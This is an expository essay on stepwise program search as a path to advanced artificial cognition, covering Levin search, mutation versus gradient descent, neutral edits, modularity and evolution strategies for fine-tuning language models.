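# Stepwise search over programs as a route to advanced artificial cognition

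## The parts of a search over programs

Stepwise program search is a way of making software in which an automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, produces the finished program. The procedure starts from some program, often a useless one, changes it slightly, tests whether the change makes it better at a task, keeps the better version, and repeats. Any artificial mind that runs on a computer is a program, so one way to get such a mind is to search the programs a computer can run.

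The proposal dates back to the start of the field. Turing (1950), which introduced the imitation game as a test for thinking machines, estimated that programming a successful player by hand would take about sixty workers fifty years. Turing suggested instead writing a simple "child machine", teaching it, seeing how well it learned, then altering it and trying again. He compared the alterations to mutation and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because the edits would not have to be random. An experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could try a change aimed at fixing it.

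The goal of the search is advanced cognition, meaning the ability to solve new problems across many fields at or above the level of human experts. The novelty of the problems matters as much as their range. The computer scientist Leonid Levin observes in *Notes for Miscellaneous Lectures* that insect brains solve hard problems very efficiently, and that the human advantage lies in problems "on which evolution did not train generations of our ancestors". A program that only plays chess, however well, does not meet the definition. The definition concerns only performance and leaves open whether a system that meets it would be conscious.

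### The loop

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed one of the simplest searches. Their program is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. The search starts with some setting of the weights and measures how badly the network does its task. It then adds a small random number to each weight and measures again. If the result is no worse, the search keeps the new weights; otherwise it restores the old ones. Then it makes another random change.

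The names for the parts of a search apply well beyond neural networks. Program space is the set of all programs that can be written in a given language, or obtained by setting the weights of a given network. The neighbourhood of the current program is the set of programs that a single edit can reach. The source of edits proposes the next program. Here it is random numbers, but elsewhere it is a hand-written rule or a language model. An evaluator runs each program and computes its score, which researchers call fitness in evolutionary methods and loss or reward in machine learning (a lower loss is better). Picturing the score as a height above each point of program space gives a landscape with peaks, slopes and flat regions. The budget is the amount of computing that the search can use.

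In the essay *Software 2.0*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described neural network training as a search over programs. A programmer writing ordinary code chooses a single point in program space, line by line, while one designing a network specifies a continuous region of that space and has the computer search it for a good point. In a later comment, reproduced in Willison (2025), Karpathy says the evaluator must make it possible to start a new attempt, make a great many attempts, and reward each one automatically.

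### Mutation and gradient descent

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. This method calculates the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss (the network's score) changes with each weight (an adjustable number in the program). It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. At first this looks different from a search, because it calculates its changes instead of trying random ones and discarding the bad ones.

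Whitelam and colleagues proved that mutation search and gradient descent coincide when the mutations are small enough. Over short distances, a smooth loss landscape is close to a tilted plane, so half of all random steps lead uphill, and the search rejects them. The remaining steps vary in direction, but their average is in the direction of steepest descent. If σ is the typical size of the random change to one weight, the network drifts downhill by about 0.4σ per attempt, with random jitter. A more lenient rule, which sometimes accepts a worse network, gives ordinary gradient descent plus noise. This requires only one network rather than a population. The proof is exact only as the mutations shrink towards zero, but the match was also visible in their simulations with mutations of finite size.

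The same formulas show how mutation differs from gradient descent. In a network with a million weights, a mutation that changes each weight by about σ moves the whole network a distance of about 1,000σ, but an accepted mutation moves it only 0.8σ downhill on average, so nearly all of the movement is sideways. Gradient descent avoids this waste because one calculation gives the slope for every weight.

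Natural selection belongs to the same family. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the change in a program's or an organism's parameters as Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The force f is the slope of performance, M rescales the step, b collects effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In gradient descent, f is the slope at a single point. In a population of organisms, f comes from comparing many variants to see which traits go with success. M is the variation present, so a population with no variation in some direction cannot change in that direction. Frank presents the law as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis. It explains why the methods resemble each other, but it also holds for searches that make no progress.

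All of this requires a gradient. The text of an ordinary program has none, because its symbols can't be changed by small amounts, so a search over source code has to get its edits some other way. Even among networks, Whitelam and colleagues note that schemes which rewire the network, or in which a population of networks exchange information, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

### What it costs to search blind

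There are 2^L strings of L bits, so an unguided search for one particular 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen typed characters, may have to try 2^100 of them, or roughly 10^30. A computer that tested a billion programs a second would need some 40 trillion years. Some programs also never stop, so a search that tried them one after another would hang on the first of these.

Levin solved the second difficulty in 1973 and quantified the first exactly. His method, now called Levin search or universal search, applies to problems whose answers are easy to check even if they are hard to find. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of length L a share 2^-L of the time, so each extra bit halves the share. The programs must be written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than one. In practice, the search goes in rounds, as *Optimal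 Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) describes. Each round has a total allowance of T steps, and every program gets at most its share of T. If nothing solves the problem, the allowance doubles for the next round. A program that needs t steps to produce its answer and have it checked will finish once T reaches 2^L × t. The earlier rounds together at most double the total number of steps.

Finding a 100-bit program that runs in 1,000 steps takes about 10^30 × 1,000 = 10^33 steps. At a billion steps a second, a machine would find a 20-bit program with the same running time in about a second, a 40-bit program in under two weeks, and a 60-bit program in about 37,000 years.

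*Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin) states that every problem of this type has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a small added term. But the constant factor is 2^L, where L is the length of the best program, and this cancels the benefit. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) reduced the factor to 5 for programs that provably do their job within a provable time, but added a constant that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber remarks that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense within this universe. A factor of 2^500 corresponds to a program of 500 bits, about one line of text, and it is hard to believe that a child machine of Turing's kind could be that short.

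Levin search needs so much computation because it uses so little information from each run. It treats a program that gets 99 out of 100 answers right the same as one that prints garbage, and neither result affects what it tries next.

### Preferring some programs to others

The share 2^-L is one example of a prior over programs, a preference for some programs over others before any is tested. Schmidhuber's version of the search accepts any prior. If the prior gives a program probability P, finding it takes about t/P steps, so doubling the probability of the right program halves the number of steps. In one experiment, Schmidhuber's system first learned to write k ones followed by k twos, for k up to 30, then solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with up to 30 disks, which takes more than a billion moves. The system reused what it had found in the easier task to change the probabilities of later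 instructions. This sped up the search a thousandfold, about as much as shortening the program by ten bits would. The gain is real, though Schmidhuber had also supplied a programming language with instructions suited to the puzzle.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff gave the classic answer to the question of which prior to use in the absence of any experience. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) introduces his prior with a string of one hundred 1s. A fair coin produces that string with probability 2^-100, the same as any other string of that length, yet anybody who saw it would suspect a simple rule. Solomonoff's prior quantifies this suspicion by giving the string the probability that a universal computer would print it if its program were generated by coin flips. Every program p that prints the string contributes 2^-length(p), so short programs dominate the sum, but every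 program that fits the data counts.

A predictor built on this prior would learn very quickly. If the data come from a process that a computer can simulate, the predictor's expected squared errors over an endless sequence add up to at most 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest description of that process. If that description is 100 bits long, the total is at most 35.

No computer can calculate this sum exactly, because doing so requires knowing which programs eventually print the string and stop. Turing's halting problem rules out any general method for distinguishing a program that will never stop from one that has not stopped yet. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate towards the true value, but one can never know how far it still has to go. Levin's method is the closest that a computer can run. It ranks programs by length L plus the logarithm of running time t, which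 is equivalent to ranking them by 2^L × t, so search time again grows exponentially with program length. Solomonoff's prior therefore serves as an ideal against which to compare other priors. In working searches, the preference for some programs over others comes from the choice of programming language, the design of a network, or a language model trained on a large amount of human code.

### Three conditions

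Recognising partial success can greatly shorten a search. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, consider a tree of 100 two-way choices with one correct leaf, which is the same problem as writing a 100-bit program one bit at a time. Without hints, there are 2^100 leaves to search. If there are 1,000 recognisable markers halfway down, one on the right path and 999 misleading, finding them all and searching below each takes about 1,001 × 2^51 visits. At a billion visits a second, this reduces the search time from 40 trillion years to about 70. They also prove that with q markers, each at most a levels below an earlier one, and the solution at most a levels below one of them, no algorithm can in general average fewer than (q+1) × 2^(a−1) visits. This bound grows exponentially with the gap between markers but only in proportion to their number,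 including false ones. The guarantee for their own algorithm depends on how well it chooses where to restart, and a follow-up, *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026), builds on this dependence.

A stepwise search can therefore reach advanced cognition if a path of small steps leads there, each step produces a detectable improvement in the score, and the total computation is feasible. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant formalized similar requirements for biological evolution in *Evolvability* (2009). In his model, each generation can try only a limited number of variants, an improvement must be large enough to detect in a limited number of trials, and evolution must reach the target in a limited number of generations. "Limited" means that the number grows no faster than a power of the problem's size n, such as n², rather than exponentially, such as 2^n.

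Without the limit on variants, a single edit could replace the entire program, so there would trivially be a path between any two programs. Finding the right edit would then be the same blind search as before. Smaller edits make each choice manageable, but they also make it more likely that the path breaks off.

A path also helps only if the score can guide the search along it. Valiant proves that, when all inputs are equally likely, selection can find rules of the form "x1 and x4 are both true" by adding, dropping or swapping one variable at a time. With n variables, there are only about n² such edits, and whenever the current rule falls short, some edit either brings a measurable gain or leaves the score about the same and lets the search continue. Parity rules, which depend on whether an odd number of certain variables are true, have just as short a path, since the right set of variables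 can again be built up one by one. But a guess with a single variable wrong agrees with the target on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a guess with every variable wrong, so selection needs exponentially many generations or an exponentially large population. Other learning methods, which can use individual examples instead of total scores, learn parity rules efficiently.

Valiant's theorems concern small logical functions, and an amount of computation that grows like a power of n can still be impractical. The computing time for an actual search is the number of steps, times the number of edits tried per step, times the time needed to score one program. Ten thousand steps with a million trials each, at one second per trial, would take about 320 years on one machine, or twelve days on ten thousand machines. If each trial took a month, because it took that long to test whether a program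 could do an expert's work, the same search would take more than 80,000 years on ten thousand machines.

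## How small edits change what a program does

Whether a path of small steps leads to a better program depends on what a typical small edit does. A five-line routine is enough to show the range. This one, in the programming language Python, finds the largest number in a list called `xs`:

```
best = xs[0]
for x in xs:
    if x > best:
        best = x
return best
```

The routine takes the first number as the best so far (Python counts positions from zero), then goes through the list and replaces the best with each larger number it reaches. Each of the twelve edits below changes a single token (a name, number, symbol or keyword).

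| Result | Line | Edit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | `>` becomes `>=` | An equal number replaces the best, to no effect |
| No change | 3 | `if` becomes `while` | The inner loop stops after one pass |
| No change | 1 | `0` becomes `1` | Same answer, except for a crash on one-item lists |
| Crash | 1 | `=` disappears | The text is no longer valid Python |
| Crash | 1 | `0` becomes `x` | `x` has no value yet |
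| Crash | 2 | `xs` becomes `best` | Python cannot loop over a single number |
| Wrong answer | 3 | `best` becomes `x` | Returns the first item |
| Wrong answer | 3 | `>` becomes `!=` (not equal) | Returns the last item |
| Wrong answer | 4 | `=` becomes `+=` (add) | The list 3, 7, 2 gives 10 |
| Wrong answer | 5 | `best` becomes `x` | Returns the last item |
| Wrong answer | 5 | `best` becomes `xs` | Returns the whole list |
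| Useful variant | 3 | `>` becomes `<` | Returns the smallest number |

Suppose the score is the share of correct answers on random lists of five different numbers. The three harmless edits keep the score at 100%. Returning the first or last item is right a fifth of the time by chance, and the `+=` version does about as well. All the other edits score zero, including the one useful variant, which returns the smallest number instead of the largest.

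Edits can also interact. Changing `if` to `while` or `>` to `>=` is harmless on its own, but a program with both changes never stops. After the first pass, `best` equals `x`, so the test `x >= best` stays true.

To a person, asking for the second-largest number instead of the largest is a small change. This routine would need a second variable, rules for updating it and a new last line, and a search would have to make the first of these additions before the tests showed any improvement. `sorted(xs)[-1]`, which sorts the list and takes the last item, also finds the largest number, but it needs only the 1 changed to a 2. Programs that behave identically can therefore differ greatly in what a small edit can turn them into.

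### McCarthy's two difficulties

In the 1950s, the only known way to make a machine that could learn any behaviour was to have it generate behaviours and try them out, as Richard Friedberg did with machine-code programs. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), the computer scientist John McCarthy named two difficulties with this method. The first was that "the density of interesting behaviors is incredibly low". The second, which he considered more important, was that a small and interesting change in behaviour usually has no simple representation in the program.

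McCarthy compared making small edits to a program to mutating an animal whose genes were a set of blueprints. A mutation would usually produce a wart, parts that failed to meet, or a drawing that nobody could build an animal from. His example from computing was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which could adjust the weight it gave to various features of a position. Nothing that existed or had been proposed at the time could have discovered a strategic principle such as the "opposition" in checkers, because no small adjustment to the weights corresponded to it.

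For a stepwise search, it makes sense to rank the lack of simple representations for interesting changes as a greater difficulty than the low density of good programs. Low density defeats a search that samples programs blindly, but a stepwise search only needs good programs to be common near its current one. They won't be common there if interesting changes have no simple representation.

McCarthy concluded that a system meant to evolve human-level intelligence must be able to express interesting changes simply. It would also need to represent any behaviour, improve nearly every part of itself (including the part that does the improving), recognise partial success, and build subroutines, pieces of code that other code can use as units. He then set the search aside and worked on a program that people could improve by telling it facts, because he held that a program can learn only what it could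 also be told.

### Flat ground and cliffs

In the table, every edit either left the score at 100% or dropped it to about 20% or below. Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. On difficult problems, he wrote, a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a large one. A search that takes small steps wanders across the flat top without gaining information, and steps large enough to leave it are too large for hill climbing. Minsky thought that finding any significant peak was a harder problem than escaping a minor one, though people often supposed that getting stuck on a minor peak was the main danger.

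He allowed that climbing might still work with a different "heuristic connection", his term for whatever structure makes two candidates count as neighbours. The mesas therefore depend on both the problem and the way of editing, and a better way of editing could remove them.

Half a century later, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, measured how often a random edit to a real program is neutral, meaning that the program still passes all its tests. They took 22 programs, including 14 off-the-shelf ones such as the search tool grep, and applied single edits to copies of them. Each edit copied, deleted or swapped statements in the source code, or instructions in the lower-level assembly code. They edited only code that the tests ran, and counted variants that compiled to the same instructions only once. On average, 36.8% of the edits were neutral. They call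 this share a program's mutational robustness, and the lowest for any program was 21.2%.

Tests too weak to notice the damage explain only some of the neutral edits. The neutral share was 43.7% in the off-the-shelf programs, whose tests ran less than 40% of the code on average, but it was still 26.7% in four sorting programs whose tests ran every instruction. Schulte and colleagues also checked 35 neutral edits to bubble sort, a simple sorting method, by hand and found that all 35 variants sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal variables in ways that did not matter, six did some redundant work, and the other seven had similarly minor differences.

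In the bubble sort test, 84.8% of the variants compiled and ran without crashing. About 15% of edits made the program fail to compile or crash, a little over a quarter were harmless, and nearly 60% let it run to the end but gave wrong output. Software is less brittle than its reputation, at least in the sense that most random edits to this program did not crash it.

These figures confirm the flat ground in Minsky's picture but are weaker evidence about the cliffs, because a variant that failed one test out of 13,000 counted as broken, just like one that failed them all. Haraldsson, Woodward and colleagues used a finer score, the proportion of tests passed, on three small Python programs, and again found that a single edit often left the score unchanged.

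A neutral share of 37% does little harm to a search by itself, since it wastes only slightly more than a third of the trials. The share can be much higher in deeply nested code, where results pass through many operations before reaching the output, because most operations lose information. Adding 3 and 5 gives 8, and so does adding 2 and 6, so the rest of the program runs the same either way. The effect of an edit can disappear at each such step.

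In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) measured how quickly disturbances inside a program vanish. Genetic programming breeds a population of programs by mutating them or swapping parts between them. Langdon bred ten programs that compute the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), then ran each one repeatedly, replacing a single intermediate value with a random number each time. In 9.7 million trials, 99.7% of the outputs stayed the same. Adding 1 to the value instead of replacing it gave nearly the same result. The share of disturbances that persisted fell a hundredfold with every 14 to 23 levels of nesting. If edits to the code left the output unchanged equally often, a search would need more than 300 trials on average to find one that changed it.

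These programs are an extreme case. They evolved for 1,000 generations with no size limit, and the largest grew to 131,159 operations and values, though about thirty are enough for the task. Langdon also disturbed values during a run rather than editing the code. The later *Deep Mutations have Little Impact* (Langdon, 2024) tested code edits to an image-processing program written in C. More than 53% of the edited versions compiled and produced identical output, and changes more than 30 function calls deep almost never affected the output.

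An edit can go undetected even when its effect on the program persists. Du, Palepu and Jones, in *Ripples of a Mutation* (2024), followed more than 43,000 edits through 1.1 million test runs. When an edit corrupted a program's internal state, the corruption frequently lasted to the end of the run, but the test did not always fail. Checking that internal state would have caught many of the edits that survived testing. Some edits therefore score the same as the original program only because of how it is tested, and better tests could give a search differences in score to follow.

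Langdon's remedy for edits hidden by depth is to keep programs shallow. Langdon (2023) found that evolved programs working with decimal numbers improved most readily at depths of 10 to 100 levels. Langdon (2024) proposed building large systems like a mangrove swamp, out of many small programs that each stay close to the environment that scores them. This would make the effects of edits easier to detect, but the proposal does not explain how a collection of shallow programs would come to do the work of a deep one.

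### Chains of neutral edits

A neutral edit keeps a program's score the same but changes its neighbours, the programs one edit away. The `while` version of the five-line routine gives the same answers as the original, but one of its neighbours runs forever, and none of the original's do. A neutral edit can also add a neighbour that scores higher. A search that accepts neutral edits can therefore move between equally good programs and try new neighbours at each.

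If any of twelve statements would work equally well at one place in a program, but only one of them makes a further improvement possible, a search that rejects neutral edits may keep the wrong statement indefinitely. A search that accepts them drifts among the twelve and has the right one about a twelfth of the time, which gives it a chance to find the improvement. But if ten such places must all hold the right statement at once, only one in 12^10 programs, or about 62 billion, has the full set. Drift therefore works well when an improvement depends on a few neutral edits but is hopeless when it depends on many, because the search has no way to tell which neutral edits matter.

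Real programs can accumulate many edits and still pass their tests. Schulte and colleagues started from an insertion sort of fewer than 200 assembly instructions and accumulated neutral edits, which leave the test results unchanged, in a population of 100 variants. After 250 steps, all the variants still passed the tests and had become more tolerant of further edits. Part of this increase in tolerance came from useless extra instructions, but a small increase remained when the programs were not allowed to grow.

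Drift can also accumulate useful changes by chance. In another experiment, Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and made 5,000 neutral variants of each program, without using any test that could detect the bugs. The variants fixed 12 of the 55 bugs, spread across eight of the programs, and about 88% of the repairs changed code somewhere other than the bug itself. Only 207 of the 55,000 variants fixed a bug, but these repairs existed before anyone had written a test for it.

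It is less clear whether this kind of variety speeds up a search in general. Schulte and colleagues cite earlier work in which neutral edits helped to evolve digital circuits, and a study of robot movement in which long neutral periods brought no measurable benefit. They suspected that neutrality explained the success of GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for existing C programs, but had no definitive evidence. In their retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe GenProg mainly as an existence proof that a machine could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. GenProg proves that some improvements are a few edits away from working software. But a program with one bug is already very close to a good program, and people have written nearly all of it.

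The technique is still in use. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) explores networks of neutral edits to deep-learning programs to find alternative repairs for the same fault.

### Parts that survive interruption

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives a reason to expect that complex things can arise step by step. In its parable, two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of 1,000 parts each, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so each call undoes at most the unit he is assembling.

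Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added. Tempus completes a watch without interruption with probability 0.99^1000, or about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (a hundred small units, ten larger ones and the watch itself) but finishes each without interruption nine times out of ten. Simon estimated that Hora would be about 4,000 times as fast.

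The estimate was off by a factor of two because Simon combined his ratios incorrectly. Saltzer (1996) gives the correct method in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, teaching notes for an MIT course. If p is the chance of an interruption per part, an assembly of k parts takes on average ((1 − p)^−k − 1)/p steps. With p = 0.01, Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps. Each of Hora's ten-part assemblies takes about 10.6 steps and the whole watch takes 1,174, so Hora is 1,973 times as fast. Hora would need 1,110 steps without interruptions, so they add only about 6%. Tempus's average number of steps grows exponentially with the number of parts in the watch, while Hora's exponent stays at ten and a bigger watch only requires more assemblies.

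Simon concluded that the time evolution needs depends on the number of stable intermediate forms. The same applies to programs if a search can finish a piece of code, keep it, and build on it. But Simon's parable assumes that the watchmaker Hora already knows which units to make. Saltzer points out that the right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones. A ten-part unit also can't tell the time, so a buyer who tests only finished watches has no reason to pay for one. McCarthy had seen the same problem with subroutines, whose effect is "not usually good or bad in itself".

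### How bodies make small changes work

McCarthy found it hard to see how genes could describe so many different animals and still allow so many interesting changes through small mutations. Biologists can now explain much of this. In *The Theory of Facilitated Variation* (2007), Gerhart and Kirschner argue that most new animal traits since the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, involve very little new machinery. Cells use old processes in new combinations and amounts, and at new times and places. About 79% of mouse genes have recognisable sequences from before the Cambrian.

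An arrangement they call weak regulatory linkage makes this possible. The cell already contains complete processes, such as the one that builds nerve tissue, but normally suppresses them. A simple signal lifts the suppression, and the whole process runs. The signal carries no instructions, so evolution can move, strengthen or replace it without redesigning the process. In finches, for example, a mutation that changes the amount of a single growth factor reshapes the whole beak, and bone, muscle and blood vessels adjust to each other as they grow. In McCarthy's terms, the genome is more like a short program that calls a large library, much as `sorted(xs)[-1]` does, than like a blueprint.

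The drawback is that evolution can barely change the library itself. Gerhart and Kirschner note that most changes to the working parts of these conserved genes are lethal. Their theory explains how animals vary easily once they have the core processes, but not how those processes originated, since most arose before the period it covers.

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested in simulation whether selection can produce this kind of flexibility. They evolved small logic circuits and scored each by the share of input combinations it got right. One goal was to report whether x differs from y or w differs from z. The goal stayed fixed in some runs, while in others it changed to a related one every 20 generations, for example by replacing "x differs from y" with "x equals y".

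After a few thousand generations, the circuits that had evolved under changing goals could usually adapt to a change of goal with one or two mutations, even though about half of their outputs had to change. Circuits from the fixed-goal runs needed about five times as many mutations. The flexible circuits had evolved a separate module for each part of the goal, and a few positions in the genome acted as switches between ready-made versions of these modules. The flexible circuits also adapted quickly to some new goals, provided that these had the same general structure as the earlier ones. On goals picked at random, they did no better than the fixed-goal circuits and sometimes worse.

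Selection can therefore reshape a program's neighbourhood so that small edits do useful things, even without a designer. But this helps only with new problems that are built like the old ones. How much it helps in reaching advanced cognition depends largely on how many parts problems in different fields have in common.

### Better languages for searching

A programmer can also redesign the neighbourhood directly. In *Program Representation for General Intelligence* (2009), Looks and Goertzel address two problems with ordinary code. Programs that look alike may behave very differently, which they call chaotic execution. A search also keeps testing the same behaviour, because many programs that are written differently do the same thing. Looks and Goertzel therefore rewrite every program in a normal form, a standard layout with the redundancies removed. For example, "x and x and y" becomes "x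 and y". The search then edits only programs in normal form, using edits meant to make small changes to both the text and the behaviour.

This seems to remove the neutral variety that lets a search drift, so Looks and Goertzel deliberately restore some of it. One of their neutral edits replaces an expression x with "if true then x, else y". The program behaves the same because the condition is always true, but a later edit to the condition can bring y into use. They doubt that a search could build complex programs without such edits. But the number of possible neutral edits grows quickly with program size, so the search needs a way to identify the promising ones. Language models are one candidate for doing this. In *Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2025) evaluated them as a source of edits.

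The evidence for normal forms is thin. By 2009, Looks had shown that they make similarity in text a better guide to similarity in behaviour for logical formulas made of "and", "or" and "not". That they would do the same for a full programming language was still a hypothesis. A representation can also suit one subject and fail on the next, as experience with the discovery programs AM and Eurisko had already suggested.

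Looks and Goertzel also describe a way to create subroutines automatically. For example, a list of the expressions (a + p + q) × r, (b + p + q) × r and (c + p + q) × r takes 19 symbols in their notation. Defining f(x) as (x + p + q) × r and writing the list as f(a), f(b), f(c) takes 15. The reduction in length is modest, but the neighbourhood changes a good deal. Replacing r in all three expressions now takes one edit instead of three, which avoids two intermediate programs that might both have been useless.

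Claude Shannon showed that the average yes-or-no function of n inputs needs about 2^n/n switches, or around 36 million for 30 inputs. Minsky suggested in 1961 that the machines engineers want rarely need so many, presumably because they combine functions that have already proved useful. Such reuse also bears on McCarthy's first difficulty, since interesting behaviours may be extremely rare among all programs but still fairly common among short combinations of good parts.

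DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, turned the idea into a working cycle. It searched for programs that solved a set of tasks, found pieces of code that the solutions shared, and added the most useful pieces to its language as new instructions. It also trained a neural network to predict which instructions would help with a given task. On list problems, it built a routine for finding the largest item, used that in a routine for the nth largest, and used that to sort. Sorting took only a few instructions in the enlarged language, while the same program written in the original instructions was far too long for the search to find. DreamCoder could draw new instructions only from solutions it had already found, so some tasks had to be easy enough to solve with the original instructions.

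## How much a score tells the search

Even in a language suited to searching, a search can determine which edits to keep only by running programs and scoring them. The number of runs it needs depends on how much information each run provides.

### Bits per selection

One bit of information halves the number of possibilities. Yudkowsky applies this measure to breeding in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and only two of them reproduce, selection keeps one child in eight, which is three bits of information.

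A search that scores N candidates and keeps the best gets at most log2 N bits, because it takes that many yes-or-no answers to pick out one of N. The best of 30 gives at most 4.9 bits, and the best of a million gives at most 20. Each extra bit requires twice as many candidates. A stricter measure compares the distribution of winners with the distribution of candidates. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when a language model writes N answers and a scorer keeps the best, these distributions differ by at most log N − (N − 1)/N in natural-logarithm units, or about 3.5 bits for 30 answers.

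A pass-or-fail test gives at most one bit of information per run, and only when half of the candidates pass. If one candidate in a thousand passes, a run yields 0.011 bits on average, and if one in a million passes, 0.00002 bits. In a blind search, nearly every run is a predictable failure that yields very little information.

### The price of a gradient

A neural network computes its output through a long chain of simple operations, mostly additions and multiplications. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a gradient, runs the network once, stores the intermediate results, and then works backwards from the loss. At each operation, it combines the slope for the result with the operation's own slope to get the slopes for the inputs. The slope for each weight reuses those found further along the chain, so a single backward pass finds the slopes for all the weights. That pass takes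 about as much computation as two ordinary runs, so the whole calculation takes about as much as three, however many weights the network has.

The table compares four signals for a network with a billion weights, assuming that one run takes a second.

| Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or reject one mutation | 1 second | At most 1 bit |
| Keep the best of 1,000 mutations | 17 minutes | At most 10 bits |
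| Nudge each weight in turn | 32 years | A billion slopes |
| Backpropagation | 3 seconds | A billion slopes |

Backpropagation needs more memory than running the model, because it has to store the intermediate results. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured up to 12 times as much.

Backpropagation calculates the billion slopes from a batch of examples, so they can't contain more information about the right answers than those examples do. Their advantage over a single score for all billion weights is that they measure the effect of changing each weight separately. This helps with credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a program raised or lowered its score. Friedberg's program learner failed at credit assignment in the 1950s.

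### Estimating a gradient from scores

Backpropagation can't always supply a gradient. The score may be a count of correct answers, which changes in jumps, or the program may contain steps with no slope. Evolution strategies, a family of methods dating from the 1960s, can work with scores alone. In their modern form, they make copies of a network, add different random noise to the weights of each copy, and score them all. They then average the noise, weighting each copy's noise by how far its score is above or below the mean, and move the original network's weights a small step in the resulting direction.

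Suppose a network has two weights. Raising the first by one unit adds 3 points to the score, lowering it by one unit subtracts 3, and changing the second has no effect. Raising or lowering each weight by one unit gives four variants. For the first weight, the change in the weight multiplied by the change in the score is 3 in every variant, so the average is 3. For the second weight, the four products are 3, −3, −3 and 3, so the average is 0. Each average equals the weight's true slope. But a search that tried only the variant with both weights raised would estimate a slope of 3 for each, even though the second weight's true slope is 0. Such errors cancel only over many variants, and a large network has many weights whose slopes can be misestimated in this way.

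In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated the error in the gradient estimate for a landscape that is locally a tilted plane. With d weights and N random directions, the squared error is on average (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. For a billion weights and 30 directions, the error is therefore about 5,800 times as long as the gradient, and the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Making the error as small as the gradient would take about a billion directions, which requires no less computation than nudging each weight in turn.

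Moving sideways can make the score worse only where the landscape is curved, and Malladi and colleagues set out the usual argument for why this slows the search. The gain from a step is proportional to its size, but the possible loss from curvature is proportional to the square of its size times the squared length of the estimate. With d weights and n directions, that squared length is (d + n − 1)/n times the gradient's. The search therefore has to take steps about d/n times smaller, and needs about d/n times as many of them. By this reasoning, searching a billion weights with 30 directions per step would take about 33 million times as many steps as gradient descent.

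### Why 30 variants can be enough

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used populations of only 30 to fine-tune seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection (pretraining). Earlier experiments with evolution strategies had used populations of a thousand or more on networks with at most a few million weights.

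Qiu and colleagues' main test was Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number made from a few given ones. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight model from 31.2% to 66.8%. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation to make high-scoring answers more likely, reached about 55% with the same number of scored answers. On the smallest model, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while neither PPO nor GRPO got beyond 0.5%. The result is striking, though Countdown is a narrow test of reasoning. Qiu and colleagues did not explain why such a small population was enough.

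In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) instead reduced the computation needed for large populations. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then needs about 8,000 random numbers instead of 17 million, and Kaya and Hashemi calculated that this increases the squared error by only 0.098%. On Countdown, EGGROLL brought a 1.5-billion-weight model to 35% accuracy, against 23% for GRPO with the same hardware and time. In another experiment, it fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model with 8,192 answers generated in parallel, which is far more than 30 but still tiny compared with the number of weights.

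Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The largest population predicted text slightly better than a comparison network trained by backpropagation, but it used about 180 times as much computing time. A population of 2 did much worse. Small populations have succeeded with pretrained networks, and the pretraining seems to be why they are sufficient.

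Malladi and colleagues had proposed an explanation in 2023. They fine-tuned models with up to 66 billion weights using one random direction per step, scoring the network once with a small change in that direction added to the weights and once with it subtracted. On a 13-billion-weight model, the method came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on seven of 11 tasks. It took 20,000 steps instead of 625, a slowdown of 32 times rather than billions. They suggested that sideways movement does harm only in directions where the landscape curves. If nearly all the curvature lies in r directions, the slowdown is proportional to r and does not depend on the number of weights. They did not measure r, because that would take too much computation for a large model, but they cited earlier work in which fine-tuning succeeded within fewer than 200 dimensions.

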